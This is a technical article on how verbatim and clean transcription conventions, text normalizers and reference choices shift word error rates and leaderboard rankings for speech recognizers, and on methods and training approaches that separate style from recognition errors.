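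Formatting alone can change which recognizer looks better. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports that, on cockpit speech without normalization, Whisper Large had a WER of 68.5% and Whisper Turbo 70.2%. With the English normalizer, Large had 52.1% and Turbo 48.9%. A basic normalizer that does little more than remove punctuation and capitals gave 52.2% for Large and 49.5% for Turbo, so simple changes like these produced most of the improvement.

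Developers have also changed the list of deleted words. The *Text Normalization API* documentation for Hyperion, a speech toolkit, lists "hmm", "uh", "ah" and "eh" but not "um". A version of OpenAI's code modified by Hugging Face (2022), a company that hosts AI models, deletes 20 words, including "ah", "aha", "huh" and "hum". It treats the two sides of a hyphen as separate words, so it deletes "uh-huh", "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" completely, even when they answer a question. It also deletes "uhuh", the SALT spelling for "no", but keeps "uhhuh", the spelling for "yes".

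The same code can turn a repetition into a different number. It joins consecutive digits so that "one oh one" becomes "101", which is useful for room numbers. But if a speaker stumbles and says "I have two two dogs", the verbatim reference becomes "I have 22 dogs". If a recognizer outputs "I have two dogs", the scorer then counts a substitution of "2" for "22" instead of one missing word.

Deleting fillers and backchannels is more harmful when a program has to work out what the speakers are doing. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) reports that programs label dialogue acts, such as questions, statements and agreement, less accurately after heavy normalization or the removal of fillers. Lighter rules that kept backchannels and punctuation seemed to preserve most of the accuracy, although the researchers ran that comparison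 only once per setting. The effects also differed between the two collections of conversations. A score that ignores the deleted words is a poor guide to whether a transcript will support this kind of analysis.

### What current leaderboards compare

Before evaluators shared a normalizer, they often prepared each test set differently. In *ESB*, a benchmark for English recognizers, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2022) counted ten different preparation recipes for ten sets of recordings. They instead left the references almost unchanged, keeping capitals and treating each punctuation mark as a word. Transcribing "You're coming?" as "You're coming." therefore counted as one error in three items, a WER of 33%. They argued that a test should measure formatting because users need it to be correct.

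The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face launched in 2023, does the opposite with many of the same recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that closely follow Whisper's, removing punctuation, capitalization and fillers and standardizing numbers and spelling. By late March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 recognizers. It ranks them on short English recordings by their average WER over eight test sets, weighted equally.

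Four of those eight references keep at least some disfluencies: AMI (meetings), Earnings22 (company earnings calls), GigaSpeech (audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos) and TED-LIUM (TED talks). The other four do not, although two of those are transcripts of audiobooks, which have few disfluencies to remove.

Even the label "disfluencies" covers different styles. Wagner and colleagues found that TED-LIUM's transcripts keep repetitions but omit fillers and cut-off words, while AMI's keep all three. The normalizer deletes the common fillers from both, but it does not resolve the difference in cut-off words. A recognizer that outputs "absolu-" gains an insertion on TED-LIUM, and one that leaves it out gains a deletion on AMI, so no fixed style can be right on both. In the March ranking, the first two recognizers, from Cohere and Zoom, had average error rates of 5.42% and 5.47%, and the tenth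 had 6.05%. Gaps this small could easily depend on which recognizer's style suits the mixture of references.

In May 2026 the leaderboard added 11 private sets of recordings to make it harder for developers to train for the test. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), seven of them have reference transcripts that include disfluencies, and two of those seven are scripted speech. The default ranking leaves the private sets out, but users can include them in the average. Doing so changes the mix of transcript styles as well as the mix of accents and topics.

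Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI products, also starts from Whisper's normalizer but has rewritten some of the reference transcripts. The company's *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) explains the changes, which cover English recordings from the European Parliament (VoxPopuli) and earnings calls (Earnings22). Reviewers corrected misheard words and restored repetitions such as "the the". They kept speakers' nonstandard grammar but removed cut-off words, such as "evac-" before "evacuate", as too ambiguous to transcribe consistently. They left fillers unchanged because the normalizer would delete them. The company calls the resulting transcripts verbatim, but after normalization they are verbatim for repetitions and grammar and clean for fillers and cut-off words.

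These corrections lowered the recognizers' average WER by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. The Earnings22 drop was larger than the best recognizer's entire WER on the corrected transcripts, which was 4.1%. Many of the corrections fixed plain mistakes, such as "third counties" for "third countries". Others changed the style, such as by adding repetitions, and the company doesn't report the two effects separately. Google's Chirp 2 was the only recognizer whose WER rose on VoxPopuli, by 1.4 points, possibly because its output resembled the tidier original transcripts. The company dropped AMI because correcting it would have required too many judgment calls.

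Half of the overall score comes from a private set of scripted requests that people read aloud. The readers checked the reference transcripts, and then the company's staff did. In one sample, the speaker starts to spell an account code as "A A C", says "excuse me", and gives the right letters. The reference keeps all of it. A dictation program that output only the correct code would be more useful to most callers, but the missing words would count as deletion errors here.

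Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives the rules in force since May 2026. They accept many more equivalent forms, such as "7pm" for "7:00pm" and "Mateo" for "Matteo", but still match codes such as "F-150" strictly. One rule prevents a repeated "twelve million" from becoming 24,000,000. The company also tells recognizers that accept instructions to "transcribe the audio verbatim". A recognizer that followed this instruction exactly would output "evac-", which would be counted as an insertion error. In a separate test of whether recognizers assign words to the right speaker, the company ignores fillers but counts backchannels such as "mm-hmm" as words.

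ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was first in Artificial Analysis' ranking in February 2026, with a WER of 2.3%, but seventh on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March, with 5.83%. The two rankings cover different recordings and recognizers, so the normalizers and references can't explain the whole difference. Still, a buyer who sees only the two percentages might think the recognizer had become much less accurate in a month.

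### Rules written for English

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they lacked the linguistic knowledge to write a full normalizer for every language. Languages other than English get a basic version that deletes bracketed text, converts text to lowercase, and replaces punctuation and symbols with spaces. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that evaluators often use it without accounting for what it leaves out, and that the Open ASR Leaderboard's multilingual ranking also relies on Whisper's normalization. The basic version does not convert numbers, so if a German reference has "fünfundzwanzig" and the recognizer outputs "25", the scorer counts an error, whereas in English "twenty-five" and "25" would match.

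In some scripts, the basic version also removes parts of words. It replaces every character that the Unicode standard classes as a mark, including accents and the vowel signs of Hindi, Tamil and other Indian languages. The Hindi words का, की and के are forms of "of", and को means "to". They differ only in their vowel signs, so the normalizer reduces all four to क. A recognizer that outputs को where the speaker said का is then scored as correct.

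Longer words break into pieces. The word for the Tamil language, தமிழ், becomes the two fragments தம and ழ. A recognizer that gets only the first fragment right is charged with one error in two items instead of one error in one word. Both effects can make a recognizer look more accurate than it is. Deepgram's *How OpenAI's Text Normalization Hides Whisper's True Word Error Rate* says the company found the problem while trying to explain Whisper's surprisingly good results for Tamil. Deepgram sells a competing recognizer, but anyone can check its complaint against OpenAI's published rules. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* also cites two earlier papers on artificially improved scores for Indian scripts.

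European languages lose information too if the normalizer strips accents. Hugging Face's multilingual version does this by default, so German "schön" (beautiful) and "schon" (already) become the same word. Removing short-vowel marks does less harm in Arabic, because writers usually leave them out. QCRI's *ASR Leaderboard*, a ranking for Arabic and English from a research institute in Qatar, removes those marks and merges different forms of the letter alef, but keeps the other Arabic letters. This prevents some spelling differences from counting as errors without breaking words apart.

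## How much of the error rate is style

Cleaning rules remove only the differences their developers thought of, so some of the remaining error rate comes from style. Researchers have tried to measure how much in two ways. McNamara and colleagues score a recognizer against a verbatim and a non-verbatim transcript at once and let it match either. Wagner and colleagues subtract from the ordinary WER the part that comes from lost content. On some recordings of conversation, both methods attribute half the errors or more to style, but each has flaws that can inflate the figure.

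### Two transcripts in one network

McNamara and colleagues borrowed their method from machine translation, where evaluators often accept several correct translations of a sentence. Ali and colleagues had already done something similar for Arabic spelling. In McNamara's method, a program first aligns the two human transcripts word by word. It stores the words they share once and keeps both versions wherever they differ, as alternative paths through a network. The scorer then finds the path that needs the fewest edits to become the recognizer's output.

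The verbatim and edited versions of the sentence about the store would form this network, with a bar between alternatives and a dash for no words:

[ um she | – ] she [ be working | works ] at the [ at the | – ] store on sundays

If a recognizer outputs the clean-verbatim version, "she be working at the store on sundays", its WER is 33% against the verbatim transcript alone and 29% against the edited one. In the network, the scorer skips "um she" and the repeated "at the", takes "be working", and finds no errors.

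The calculation extends the grid used for ordinary WER. In a single reference, only one word can come directly before any other, but in a network there may be several, such as "working" and "works" before "at". If v is a word in the network and u stands for any word that can come directly before it, the smallest number of edits up to v and the first j words of the hypothesis is

d(v, j) = min over all u of [ d(u, j) + 1, d(v, j−1) + 1, d(u, j−1) + c ]

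The three moves and the cost c are the same as before.

The example treats each run of differing words as a unit, which McNamara and colleagues call span-level branching. With word-level branching, the network forks at every differing word. If the aligner pairs "working" with "works", the middle fork splits into a choice between "be" and nothing, followed by a choice between "working" and "works". The scorer would then accept "she be works" and "she working", neither of which a transcriber wrote, and "she working" has a different meaning in African American English. The number of accepted sentences also grows, from 2³ = 8 with three spans to 2⁶ = 64 with six separate words. Word-level branching gave lower error rates in McNamara and colleagues' tests, but they used spans because it accepted sentences such as "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess".

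Each of the original transcripts is still a path through the network. Adding more paths can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so

word-level WER ≤ span-level WER ≤ WER against either transcript alone

This is strictly true only of the number of errors, because the WER also depends on the length of the chosen path. Suppose the network combines the verbatim and clean-verbatim versions, and a recognizer omits only the "um". The verbatim path then has one deletion in 12 words, or 8.3%, while a path that skips "um she" has one insertion in 10 words, or 10%. Since both paths have one error, the scorer could choose either. If it chooses the shorter one, the WER is higher than against the verbatim transcript alone. Over hours of speech, such ties should make little difference.

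One published result exceeds the limit by much more. On recorded earnings calls, Nvidia's Canary-1B had a WER of 14.83% against the verbatim transcript, 8.26% against the non-verbatim one and 15.69% against the network. Its output for one file included a long stretch of text that wasn't in the speech, and McNamara and colleagues' alignment program takes shortcuts, so it doesn't always find the best alignment. Without that file, the network WER was 6.71%.

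### Podcasts and earnings calls

McNamara and colleagues scored recognizers on 16 hours of American podcasts and on 10 hours of earnings calls, which have telephone-quality sound and speakers from many countries. Rev's transcribers wrote a verbatim and a clean-verbatim reference for each set. The researchers ran OpenAI's system in March 2024, so the rates (WER in %) don't reflect current products, but the effect of changing the reference is still informative.

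| Recordings | Recognizer | Verbatim reference | Non-verbatim reference | Both in a network | Only words on which both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | OpenAI | 11.21 | 9.62 | 5.45 | 4.43 |
| Podcasts | Rev verbatim | 8.03 | 12.33 | 5.43 | 4.35 |
| Podcasts | Rev non-verbatim | 12.47 | 7.06 | 5.24 | 4.29 |
| Podcasts | Parakeet-CTC (Nvidia) | 12.02 | 12.90 | 7.25 | 6.10 |
| Earnings calls | OpenAI | 13.11 | 6.41 | 4.50 | 3.83 |
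| Earnings calls | Rev verbatim | 7.74 | 14.57 | 6.35 | 5.86 |
| Earnings calls | Rev non-verbatim | 14.06 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 4.62 |
| Earnings calls | Parakeet-CTC (Nvidia) | 14.70 | 12.22 | 9.62 | 8.63 |

Rev's verbatim recognizer has a 28% lower error rate than OpenAI's when tested only against the verbatim podcast transcripts, but OpenAI's rate is 22% lower than Rev's when tested only against the non-verbatim ones. The two recognizers are practically tied when both kinds of transcript are used.

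On the earnings calls, one of Rev's recognizers had the lowest WER against each transcript alone, but OpenAI's had the lowest against both together. *Reducing Evaluation Bias in Speech Recognition* (del Rio, 2024) reports that Rev's system first appeared about 20% better than OpenAI's on average, but that the new method put OpenAI's about 15% ahead on these calls. McNamara and colleagues, who work at Rev, warn that their references may slightly favour the company's recognizers because the same pool of transcribers contributed to both. If so, OpenAI's lead on the calls may be larger than it appears.

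The share of the error rate that is due to style depends on the recording and the reference transcript as well as on the recognizer. For OpenAI's system on podcasts, the network removes 51% of the WER against the verbatim transcript and 43% of the WER against the non-verbatim one. On the earnings calls, it removes 66% and 30%, respectively.

Rule-based cleaning lowers the error rate much less. McNamara and colleagues applied one rule after another to the verbatim podcast transcripts and OpenAI's output. Deleting fillers lowered the WER from 11.21% to 10.39%, and Whisper's normalizer lowered it only to 10.31%. Removing stutters and repeated words brought it to 9.56%, and removing phrases such as "you know" to 9.23%. The rules missed repetitions of three or more words. They also could not remove the errors that arose where the transcriber had typed overlapping speech and the recognizer had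 skipped some of it.

Against the verbatim transcript, OpenAI's output had 6.9% deletions and 1.4% insertions. Against the non-verbatim transcript, it had 2.7% deletions and 4.6% insertions. Against the network, it had 2.5% deletions and 1.4% insertions, close to the lower figure for each type of error. This suggests that the recognizer's style lies between Rev's two, keeping some disfluencies and dropping others.

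The last column of the table gives the error rate on only the words where the two transcripts agree, which McNamara and colleagues call the "GOLD WER". They consider it the clearest way to compare recognizers with different styles. For OpenAI's system on podcasts, these words make up 93% of the chosen path. The published figures imply that its error rate on the other 7% was about 19%, even though the scorer would have accepted either transcriber's version. So the disputed passages probably include speech that was hard to hear, which one transcriber may have misheard. Leaving these passages out removes difficult audio as well as differences in style, so the GOLD WER probably understates how often a recognizer is wrong.

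Each recognizer's output determines its own path through the network, so the scorer divides each one's errors by a different number of words. Parakeet-CTC keeps more disfluencies than OpenAI's system, and its path through the podcast network was 1.2% longer. With the same number of errors as OpenAI's system, it would have scored 5.39% instead of 5.45%. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between the top two recognizers on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026. Counting only the agreed words reduces the difference in path length to 0.3%.

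### What the network lets through

A network with k forks has 2ᵏ paths, and transcribers wrote only two of them. Most of the other paths, which mix the two transcripts, are probably harmless, such as one that keeps one repetition and drops another. McNamara and colleagues suggest asking people to judge these mixtures, and cite a study of Japanese in which raters found 95.4% of the accepted variants plausible. But that study was about alternative spellings, which are less likely to clash than phrases from two differently edited sentences.

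Annotators can instead write the alternatives themselves. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) propose a format in *asr_eval* in which an annotator types {10|ten} where either form is correct and {well} where a word is optional. A wildcard marks unintelligible speech, for which the scorer accepts any words or none. The annotator approves each alternative, but not every combination of them.

Sedukhin and Kostin used the format to check whether a recognizer had really improved. They trained Whisper further on transcripts of Russian voice messages and relabelled 500 recordings from the matching test set. After 800 training steps, the medium-sized model's WER had improved by about 3% on the original labels under all the cleaning rules they used, but by 0% on the new labels. They conclude that the model had learned the transcribers' habits, such as their spelling of a common swear word. This is good evidence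 that training can improve a score without improving recognition. However, the wildcards would also hide any real progress on unclear speech, and about half of these short recordings contain a wildcard or an alternative.

*Vimarsha* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, combines the two approaches. Several recognizers supply candidate spellings, annotators remove the bad ones and add others, and a second group checks the result. This partly answers the objection about untested paths, but annotators may be more likely to approve a spelling they see than to think of one that no recognizer produced.

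Mistakes by transcribers are harder to deal with. If a transcriber mishears a word and the recognizer makes the same mistake, the network contains a path that counts the error as correct. Each added transcript can bring new mistakes but can never raise the WER. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge this and propose having transcribers vote when there are three or more transcripts, so that extra references correct errors instead of hiding them. They also expect cost to discourage adoption, since even two transcripts cost about twice as much as one.

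The method is also biased towards recognizers that delete disfluencies. A recognizer that drops every "um" and repetition has no errors in those places, because the non-verbatim path omits them too. One that tries to transcribe them can get them wrong. If the speaker says "um she she be working" and the output is "um he she be working", the wrong "he" is an error, while an output of "she be working" has none. Scoring with the network therefore doesn't show whether a recognizer can produce a verbatim transcript. To measure that, an evaluator has to report a separate score for each convention.

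Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) chose this leniency deliberately in *Voice of India*, a benchmark of 536 hours of telephone conversation in 15 Indian languages. The human transcripts originally included half-words and disfluencies, but the researchers made these optional to avoid penalizing what they call "intelligibility-oriented models". This suits someone who wants readable text, but a low error rate doesn't show that a recognizer kept everything the speaker said. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the systems tested, also proposed the accepted variants after seeing every recognizer's output. It doesn't seem to have gained much from this, since Sarvam Audio had the lowest error rate in 13 of the 15 languages.

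Dialect grammar can disappear in the same way. If one transcriber writes "she be working" and another changes it to "she works", a recognizer that standardizes the speaker's grammar is scored as correct because its output matches the second path. Whether to treat that change as a difference of style is an editorial decision, and in this network the person who wrote the looser transcript makes it.

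### Subtracting the lost content

Wagner and colleagues don't need a network. They first count how many words of the clean-verbatim reference are missing from the recognizer's output, and then attribute the rest of the WER to style:

content loss = missing clean-reference words / all clean-reference words

style = WER − content loss

They applied this to two test sets from the Open ASR Leaderboard. They first compared the verbatim and clean references for the same audio. The WER between them was 3.7% on TED-LIUM's talks and 12.1% on AMI's meetings, so a recognizer that made no mistakes could have an error rate of about 12% on AMI if its style didn't match the reference.

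They then scored Whisper on TED-LIUM. Its WER was 5.7% with one reference and 7.3% with the other, but its content loss was 3.8% with both. Style therefore accounts for 1.9 points (a third) of the first WER and 3.5 points (nearly half) of the second. On AMI, Wagner and colleagues attribute about 60% of Whisper's WER to style.

The formula handles insertions poorly because it counts only missing words as content loss. Every extra word counts as style, including words that nobody said. In the earlier example, the speaker said "thank you" and the recognizer output "thank you very much for watching". No reference word is missing, so the content loss is 0% and the whole WER of 200% counts as style. If a patient says "it does hurt" and the output is "it does not hurt", the content loss is again 0%, even though the invented word reverses the meaning.

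Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity elsewhere in the paper, where they describe a recognizer's insertion rate as a sign of "retained disfluencies or hallucinations". Their 60% therefore includes any text that Whisper invented. An evaluator could separate the two by looking up each inserted word in the verbatim transcript, which would contain the retained disfluencies but not the recognizer's mistakes.

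The clean references also cause problems. For AMI, GPT-4o produced them from the verbatim transcripts by removing fillers, repetitions, false starts and fragments. Wagner and colleagues say that the two versions share all their content words by construction, but this is true only if GPT-4o never deleted a "like" or an "I guess" that the speaker meant. GPT-4o also reformatted numbers and dates for readability. If the clean reference has "20" and the recognizer outputs "twenty", the difference in format can count as lost content. This error makes the style share too low, whereas invented words make it too high, so the 60% isn't even a reliable upper limit.

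The subtraction also mixes two denominators when the WER comes from a verbatim reference. Suppose a recognizer drops the four disfluent words from the sentence about the store and also misses "store". Its WER against the verbatim transcript is 5/12 (42%), and its content loss is 1/8 (12.5%). Subtracting gives 29% for style, although the four dropped disfluencies are 33% of the verbatim words. The discrepancy is much smaller on ordinary recordings, which have fewer disfluencies.

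The 60% also depends on the recognizer. Wagner and colleagues' baseline is the medium-sized Whisper model from 2022. A newer recognizer with the same style and fewer misheard words would have a lower WER, but style would account for a larger share of it.

### Scoring meaning instead of words

Another way to discount style is to count only the errors that matter to a reader. Apple did this with human judges for its podcast transcripts. The judges counted an error as major if it changed the meaning, made the text hard to read or misspelled a name. They ignored fillers, including "yeah" and "like". Across 800 segments of about 30 seconds each, the average WER was 9.2%, but the rate of major errors was 1.4%. Apple excluded episodes with a WER of 15% or more, so the gap might differ on harder recordings. The two rates also have different denominators, because Apple counts punctuation marks as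 well as words when calculating the major-error rate.

Human judgement is slow, so researchers have developed automatic semantic metrics, which use a language model to turn text into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore compares the reference and the hypothesis word by word. SemDist combines each sentence's numbers into one list and measures the angle between the two lists.

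These scores penalize differences in wording less, but they can miss serious mistakes. Toyin and colleagues give examples from people who stutter. When a recognizer output "20 percent" for "twenty percent", BERTScore was 0.99 out of 1, which is reasonable. But when the speaker meant "you're a bully" and the output was "your your bullet", it was still 0.84. SeMaScore, which combines similarity of meaning with an error rate, gave the "bullet" output only 0.37, but it also gave the harmless "20 percent" only 0.63. Toyin and colleagues conclude that neither metric, nor WER, is sufficient on its own.

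Doctors need to know whether an error could affect a patient. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians judged 298 patient utterances that a recognizer had transcribed differently from the reference. WER and the semantic metrics both correlated poorly with the clinicians' ratings. Such metrics do badly on errors like "there isn't some extra bleeding" for "there is some extra bleeding", where the text is almost the same but the meaning is the opposite.

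Ellis and colleagues then wrote instructions for a large language model to do the clinicians' rating task, and used a program to revise them after each batch of mistakes. The model's ratings matched the final ratings in 90% of cases, which is promising, but the test had only 50 examples. The clinicians had agreed on 79% of the full set before they discussed their differences, so some of the "correct" answers were close calls.

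*SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model as a judge, but the model assesses each difference separately, with the surrounding sentences as context. The scorer then counts only the errors the model classifies as consequential. In one example, the reference is "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story". One recognizer left out "not", and another kept it but added "Uh, well" at the start.

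| Output | WER | Consequential errors only |
|---|---|---|
| "not" missing | 8.33% | 8.33% |
| "Uh, well" added | 16.67% | 0% |

The output with the opposite meaning does better on WER, and the one with two extra words does better on the new score. The two scores also ranked these recognizers differently over the whole test, which consisted of Mandarin lessons and TED talks. Alibaba's had the lower ordinary error rate (9.64% against 11.13%), but ByteDance's had slightly fewer consequential errors (3.42% against 3.60%).

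For both recognizers, over 60% of the errors were inconsequential. That is similar to Wagner and colleagues' figure for AMI, but the two figures measure different things because this one includes misheard words that a reader could work out from context, which are recognition errors rather than differences of style.

Gu and colleagues checked the method against the majority view of five people. The model flagged 83% of the differences that the majority considered consequential, and the majority agreed with 86% of its flags. BERTScore flagged 91% of the consequential differences, but the majority agreed with only 21% of its flags.

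The character error rate is much simpler than SemDist but sometimes matches human judgments almost as well. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) showed people a reference and two recognizers' outputs and asked which output was better. Where everyone agreed, WER gave the preferred output the better score in 75% of cases, and the character error rate did so in 86%. The best version of SemDist scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

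The recordings were audiobooks, which contain few disfluencies, so the result is little evidence about the effect of style. Counting characters instead of words reduces the penalty for a difference of style but doesn't remove it. For the sentence about the store, the verbatim output has a WER of 50% against the clean reference and a character error rate of 37%, which is lower because the extra words are short.

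Semantic scores have their own style bias. They usually treat hesitations as harmless, so they would probably not penalise a missing "um" even where it accompanied a much slower answer, as in Smith and Clark's experiment. Text models also tend to favour standard English, so a language model used as a judge might not penalise a change from "she be working" to "she's working", even though it alters the meaning.

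## How recognizers learn a transcription style

A recognizer's style comes mostly from its training transcripts. During training, the model receives a recording and predicts the human transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program adjusts the model to make the token the transcriber typed more likely. This procedure can't distinguish what the speaker said from what the transcriber chose to write. If a transcriber heard an "um" and left it out, the program makes "um" less likely at that point, just as it would if the speaker had never said it.

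Captions therefore teach a model to omit words, because caption writers often shorten speech so that viewers can keep up. Someone captioning the sentence about the store might write "she works at the store on sundays". A model trained on that caption and its audio learns to drop the "um" and to replace "be working" with "works". A clean-verbatim transcript would teach it only to drop the "um".

Developers who need hundreds of thousands of hours of speech take transcripts from many places, so their training data mixes conventions. Suppose that speakers say "um" in many similar recordings, that a fraction q of the transcripts include it, and that the model gives it a probability of p. The average penalty during training is

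L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q. If 30% of the transcripts include the "um", the model does best by giving it a probability of 30%. A recognizer that always outputs the most likely token would omit every "um" in that case, and would keep every one if 60% of the transcripts included it. But real recordings differ, and a model can use the sound quality, the topic or the words it has already output as clues to the transcriber's convention. It may keep fillers in what sounds like a meeting and drop them in what sounds like a broadcast.

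OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts in mixed styles that were not labeled by style. According to Wagner and colleagues, Whisper may omit a hesitation, transcribe it or invent one, depending on the surrounding sound, and the spelling can vary between "um", "uuumm" and "uhmm". Some patterns are more regular. In *Reverb*, which describes Rev's openly available recognizer, Bhandari, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that other companies' models tend to omit fillers and repetitions but keep "you know", "kind of" and "like".

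### Mixed transcripts with and without labels

Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned the medium-sized Whisper model on mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts, from 0% to 100% verbatim, to see how mixed data affects a model. They trained two versions on each mixture. One received only the audio and the transcript. The other also received a label, a short series of special tokens before the transcript that marked it as verbatim or clean. A user can later choose a style by putting the same tokens at the start of the output.

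The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well each version detected disfluencies. A model that outputs 10 of a recording's 20 disfluencies and no false ones has an F1 of 67%.

Without labels, the model transcribed some disfluencies and omitted others whenever verbatim transcripts made up between about 15% and 85% of the training data. With labels, its F1 stayed near 80% at every mixture. The gap was largest at 10% verbatim data, where the version without labels had an F1 of 2%. It had trained on the same verbatim transcripts as the version with labels but almost always followed the majority style. The pattern was the same on German recordings, although none of the verbatim training data was in German.

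A developer who wants a verbatim recognizer therefore can't just add some verbatim transcripts to a large collection of captions. Without labels, nearly all of the data would have to be verbatim, and verbatim transcripts are scarce. The experiment started from a model that OpenAI had already trained, so the exact boundaries of 15% and 85% may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

Wagner and colleagues also looked for signs of competing styles among a recognizer's candidate transcripts. In beam search, a recognizer keeps several candidates as it processes a recording, then outputs one. The researchers took ten candidates for each recording, found the two that differed most, and calculated the character error rate between them. They call the median of these rates beam divergence. For example, the candidates "um she she be working" and "she be working" differ by 7 of 21 characters, or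 33%.

| Model | Disfluent speech from AMI's meetings | Clean read speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| Canary-1B (Nvidia) | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Wagner and colleagues' model, clean label | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Wagner and colleagues' model, verbatim label | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The researchers conclude that Whisper has learned competing styles and that a label makes it use one consistently. The table only partly supports this. Meetings are harder to hear than audiobooks, so some of the differences among Whisper's candidates probably come from unclear audio rather than competing styles. The labelled model had also trained on other AMI meetings, which alone could have reduced its divergence, and the researchers give no figure for a model with the same training but no labels. The last two rows differ only in the label, so the gap between them is better evidence that the label has an effect.

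### What Whisper had already encoded

A model that omits disfluencies may be unable to detect them, or may detect them and leave them out. To test which is true of Whisper, Wagner and colleagues froze all 764 million of its existing parameters, the numbers that training normally adjusts. They trained only the embeddings of 27 new tokens, the lists of numbers that represent those tokens inside the model. All the verbatim training data was in English.

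| Disfluencies detected (F1) | Original Whisper | Only new embeddings trained | Decoder also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, all types | 10.3% | 78.9% | 93.8% |
| German, repetitions | 4.1% | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| English, all types | 12.0% | 53.0% | 90.7% |
| English, repetitions | 7.6% | 45.4% | 87.2% |

If the model invented no disfluencies, an F1 of 10.3% would mean that it found about 5% of the real ones, and an F1 of 78.9% would mean that it found about 65%. The frozen parameters must already have held most of the information needed to detect German disfluencies, because the researchers had not changed how Whisper processes sound.

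Besides the style labels, Wagner and colleagues added new embeddings for "uh", "um" and 12 sounds such as laughter, so part of the improvement may come from giving the model new symbols to output. This can't explain the result for repetitions, which consist of ordinary words that Whisper could already write. Their rise from 4.1% to 82.7% is the strongest evidence that Whisper detected disfluencies it did not transcribe.

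The case is weaker for English, where the new embeddings raised the score to only 53.0%. Reaching 90.7% required training the decoder, the part of the model that produces text. The paper describes the whole progression as unlocking an existing ability, but the decoder could also have learned something new during three more passes through the training data. The German test was small, with 202 utterances, and its speakers produced planned disfluencies, which may be clearer than accidental ones.

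Labels still helped after the decoder had been trained. Without them, the German score was 60.1% instead of 93.8%. Training the labelled model on another 10,000 German verbatim recordings raised its score only to about 95%, a much smaller gain than the labels gave.

Wagner and colleagues use separate labels for disfluencies and for sounds because few collections mark both. Suppose the transcripts in one collection tag laughs, while those in another include every "um" but no laughs. Under a single verbatim label, the training program would penalize the model for missing a laugh in the first collection and for detecting one in the second. With separate labels, the model can learn that the second collection's transcripts leave out laughter.

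The same researchers can produce more verbatim data with a method they call "verbatimize". The model receives a recording and its clean transcript, copies the transcript, and inserts the disfluencies it detects in the audio. On meeting excerpts with rare technical words and names, it reproduced 96.1% of those words, compared with 6.8% from the audio alone. The audio-only figure is so low partly because the researchers chose words that a recognizer was unlikely to get from the sound. WER against the verbatim transcript fell from 12.8% to 4.4%.

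This could slow the spread of omissions from one recognizer to the next, since many large multilingual collections get their transcripts from recognizers trained on mixed data. But Wagner and colleagues trained the model only on pairs where the verbatim transcript is the clean one with words added. A caption that changes "be working" to "works" doesn't meet that condition, and the model might copy the edit into a supposedly verbatim transcript.

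### Retraining for one style or several

CrisperWhisper, an earlier model from the same group, has no setting for style. Its developers retrained Whisper on English verbatim transcripts so that it would always output disfluencies. They also gave spaces their own tokens, which helps the model find where each word begins and ends. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, CrisperWhisper had an F1 of 73.2% for English disfluencies and 60.0% for German ones, far above the original Whisper's scores.

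Retraining also made CrisperWhisper's output a poor match for clean references, with an English WER of 20.5% compared with 14.2% for Whisper. Insertions account for the whole difference, rising from 10.1% to 16.5% while the other errors hardly changed. CrisperWhisper also scored 0% for cut-off words, largely because of notation. It output something for 73.2% of the English cut-offs, but the scorer rejected all of these outputs because they lacked the hyphen that the newer model uses.

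Rev's Reverb can produce either style. Rev trained it on 120,000 hours of audio with verbatim transcripts and 80,000 hours with non-verbatim ones. The model uses extra weights in its first and last layers to control the style. Other researchers had developed this technique for choosing the output language of a multilingual recognizer. In the version for researchers, users set the style with a number from 0 (non-verbatim) to 1 (verbatim). The version for software developers offers only 0 and 1.

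Bhandari and colleagues show the effect on one podcast utterance. All three outputs contain "try and understand which ones there are" but differ in the words before and after it.

| Setting | Before | After | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | and and if you if you | you it's it's a it's a long list | 21 |
| Halfway | and if you if you | you it's a long list | 17 |
| Non-verbatim | and if you | it's a long list | 14 |

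The halfway setting drops the repeated "and" and "it's a" but keeps "if you if you". It also keeps the abandoned "you" before "it's", which a reader could easily mistake for a recognition error. Rev reports that readers prefer this setting for captions, because it reduces hesitations without losing content. But Rev's training transcripts come in only two styles, so no written convention defines what the halfway setting should keep.

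The halfway output can't match either kind of reference exactly. It has four deletions when scored against the 21-word verbatim output, a WER of 19%, and three insertions when scored against the 14-word non-verbatim output, a WER of 21%. An evaluator with only those two references would penalize the style that Rev recommends for captions.

### Settings in current products

Many commercial recognizers now let customers choose a style. According to Microsoft's documentation, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 produces a transcript "optimized" for readability by default, and customers who want fillers and other disfluencies have to request the verbatim style. Mansoor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime include disfluencies by default. A customer who switches from Google to Microsoft without changing any settings might therefore mistake the missing fillers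 for a change in how callers speak.

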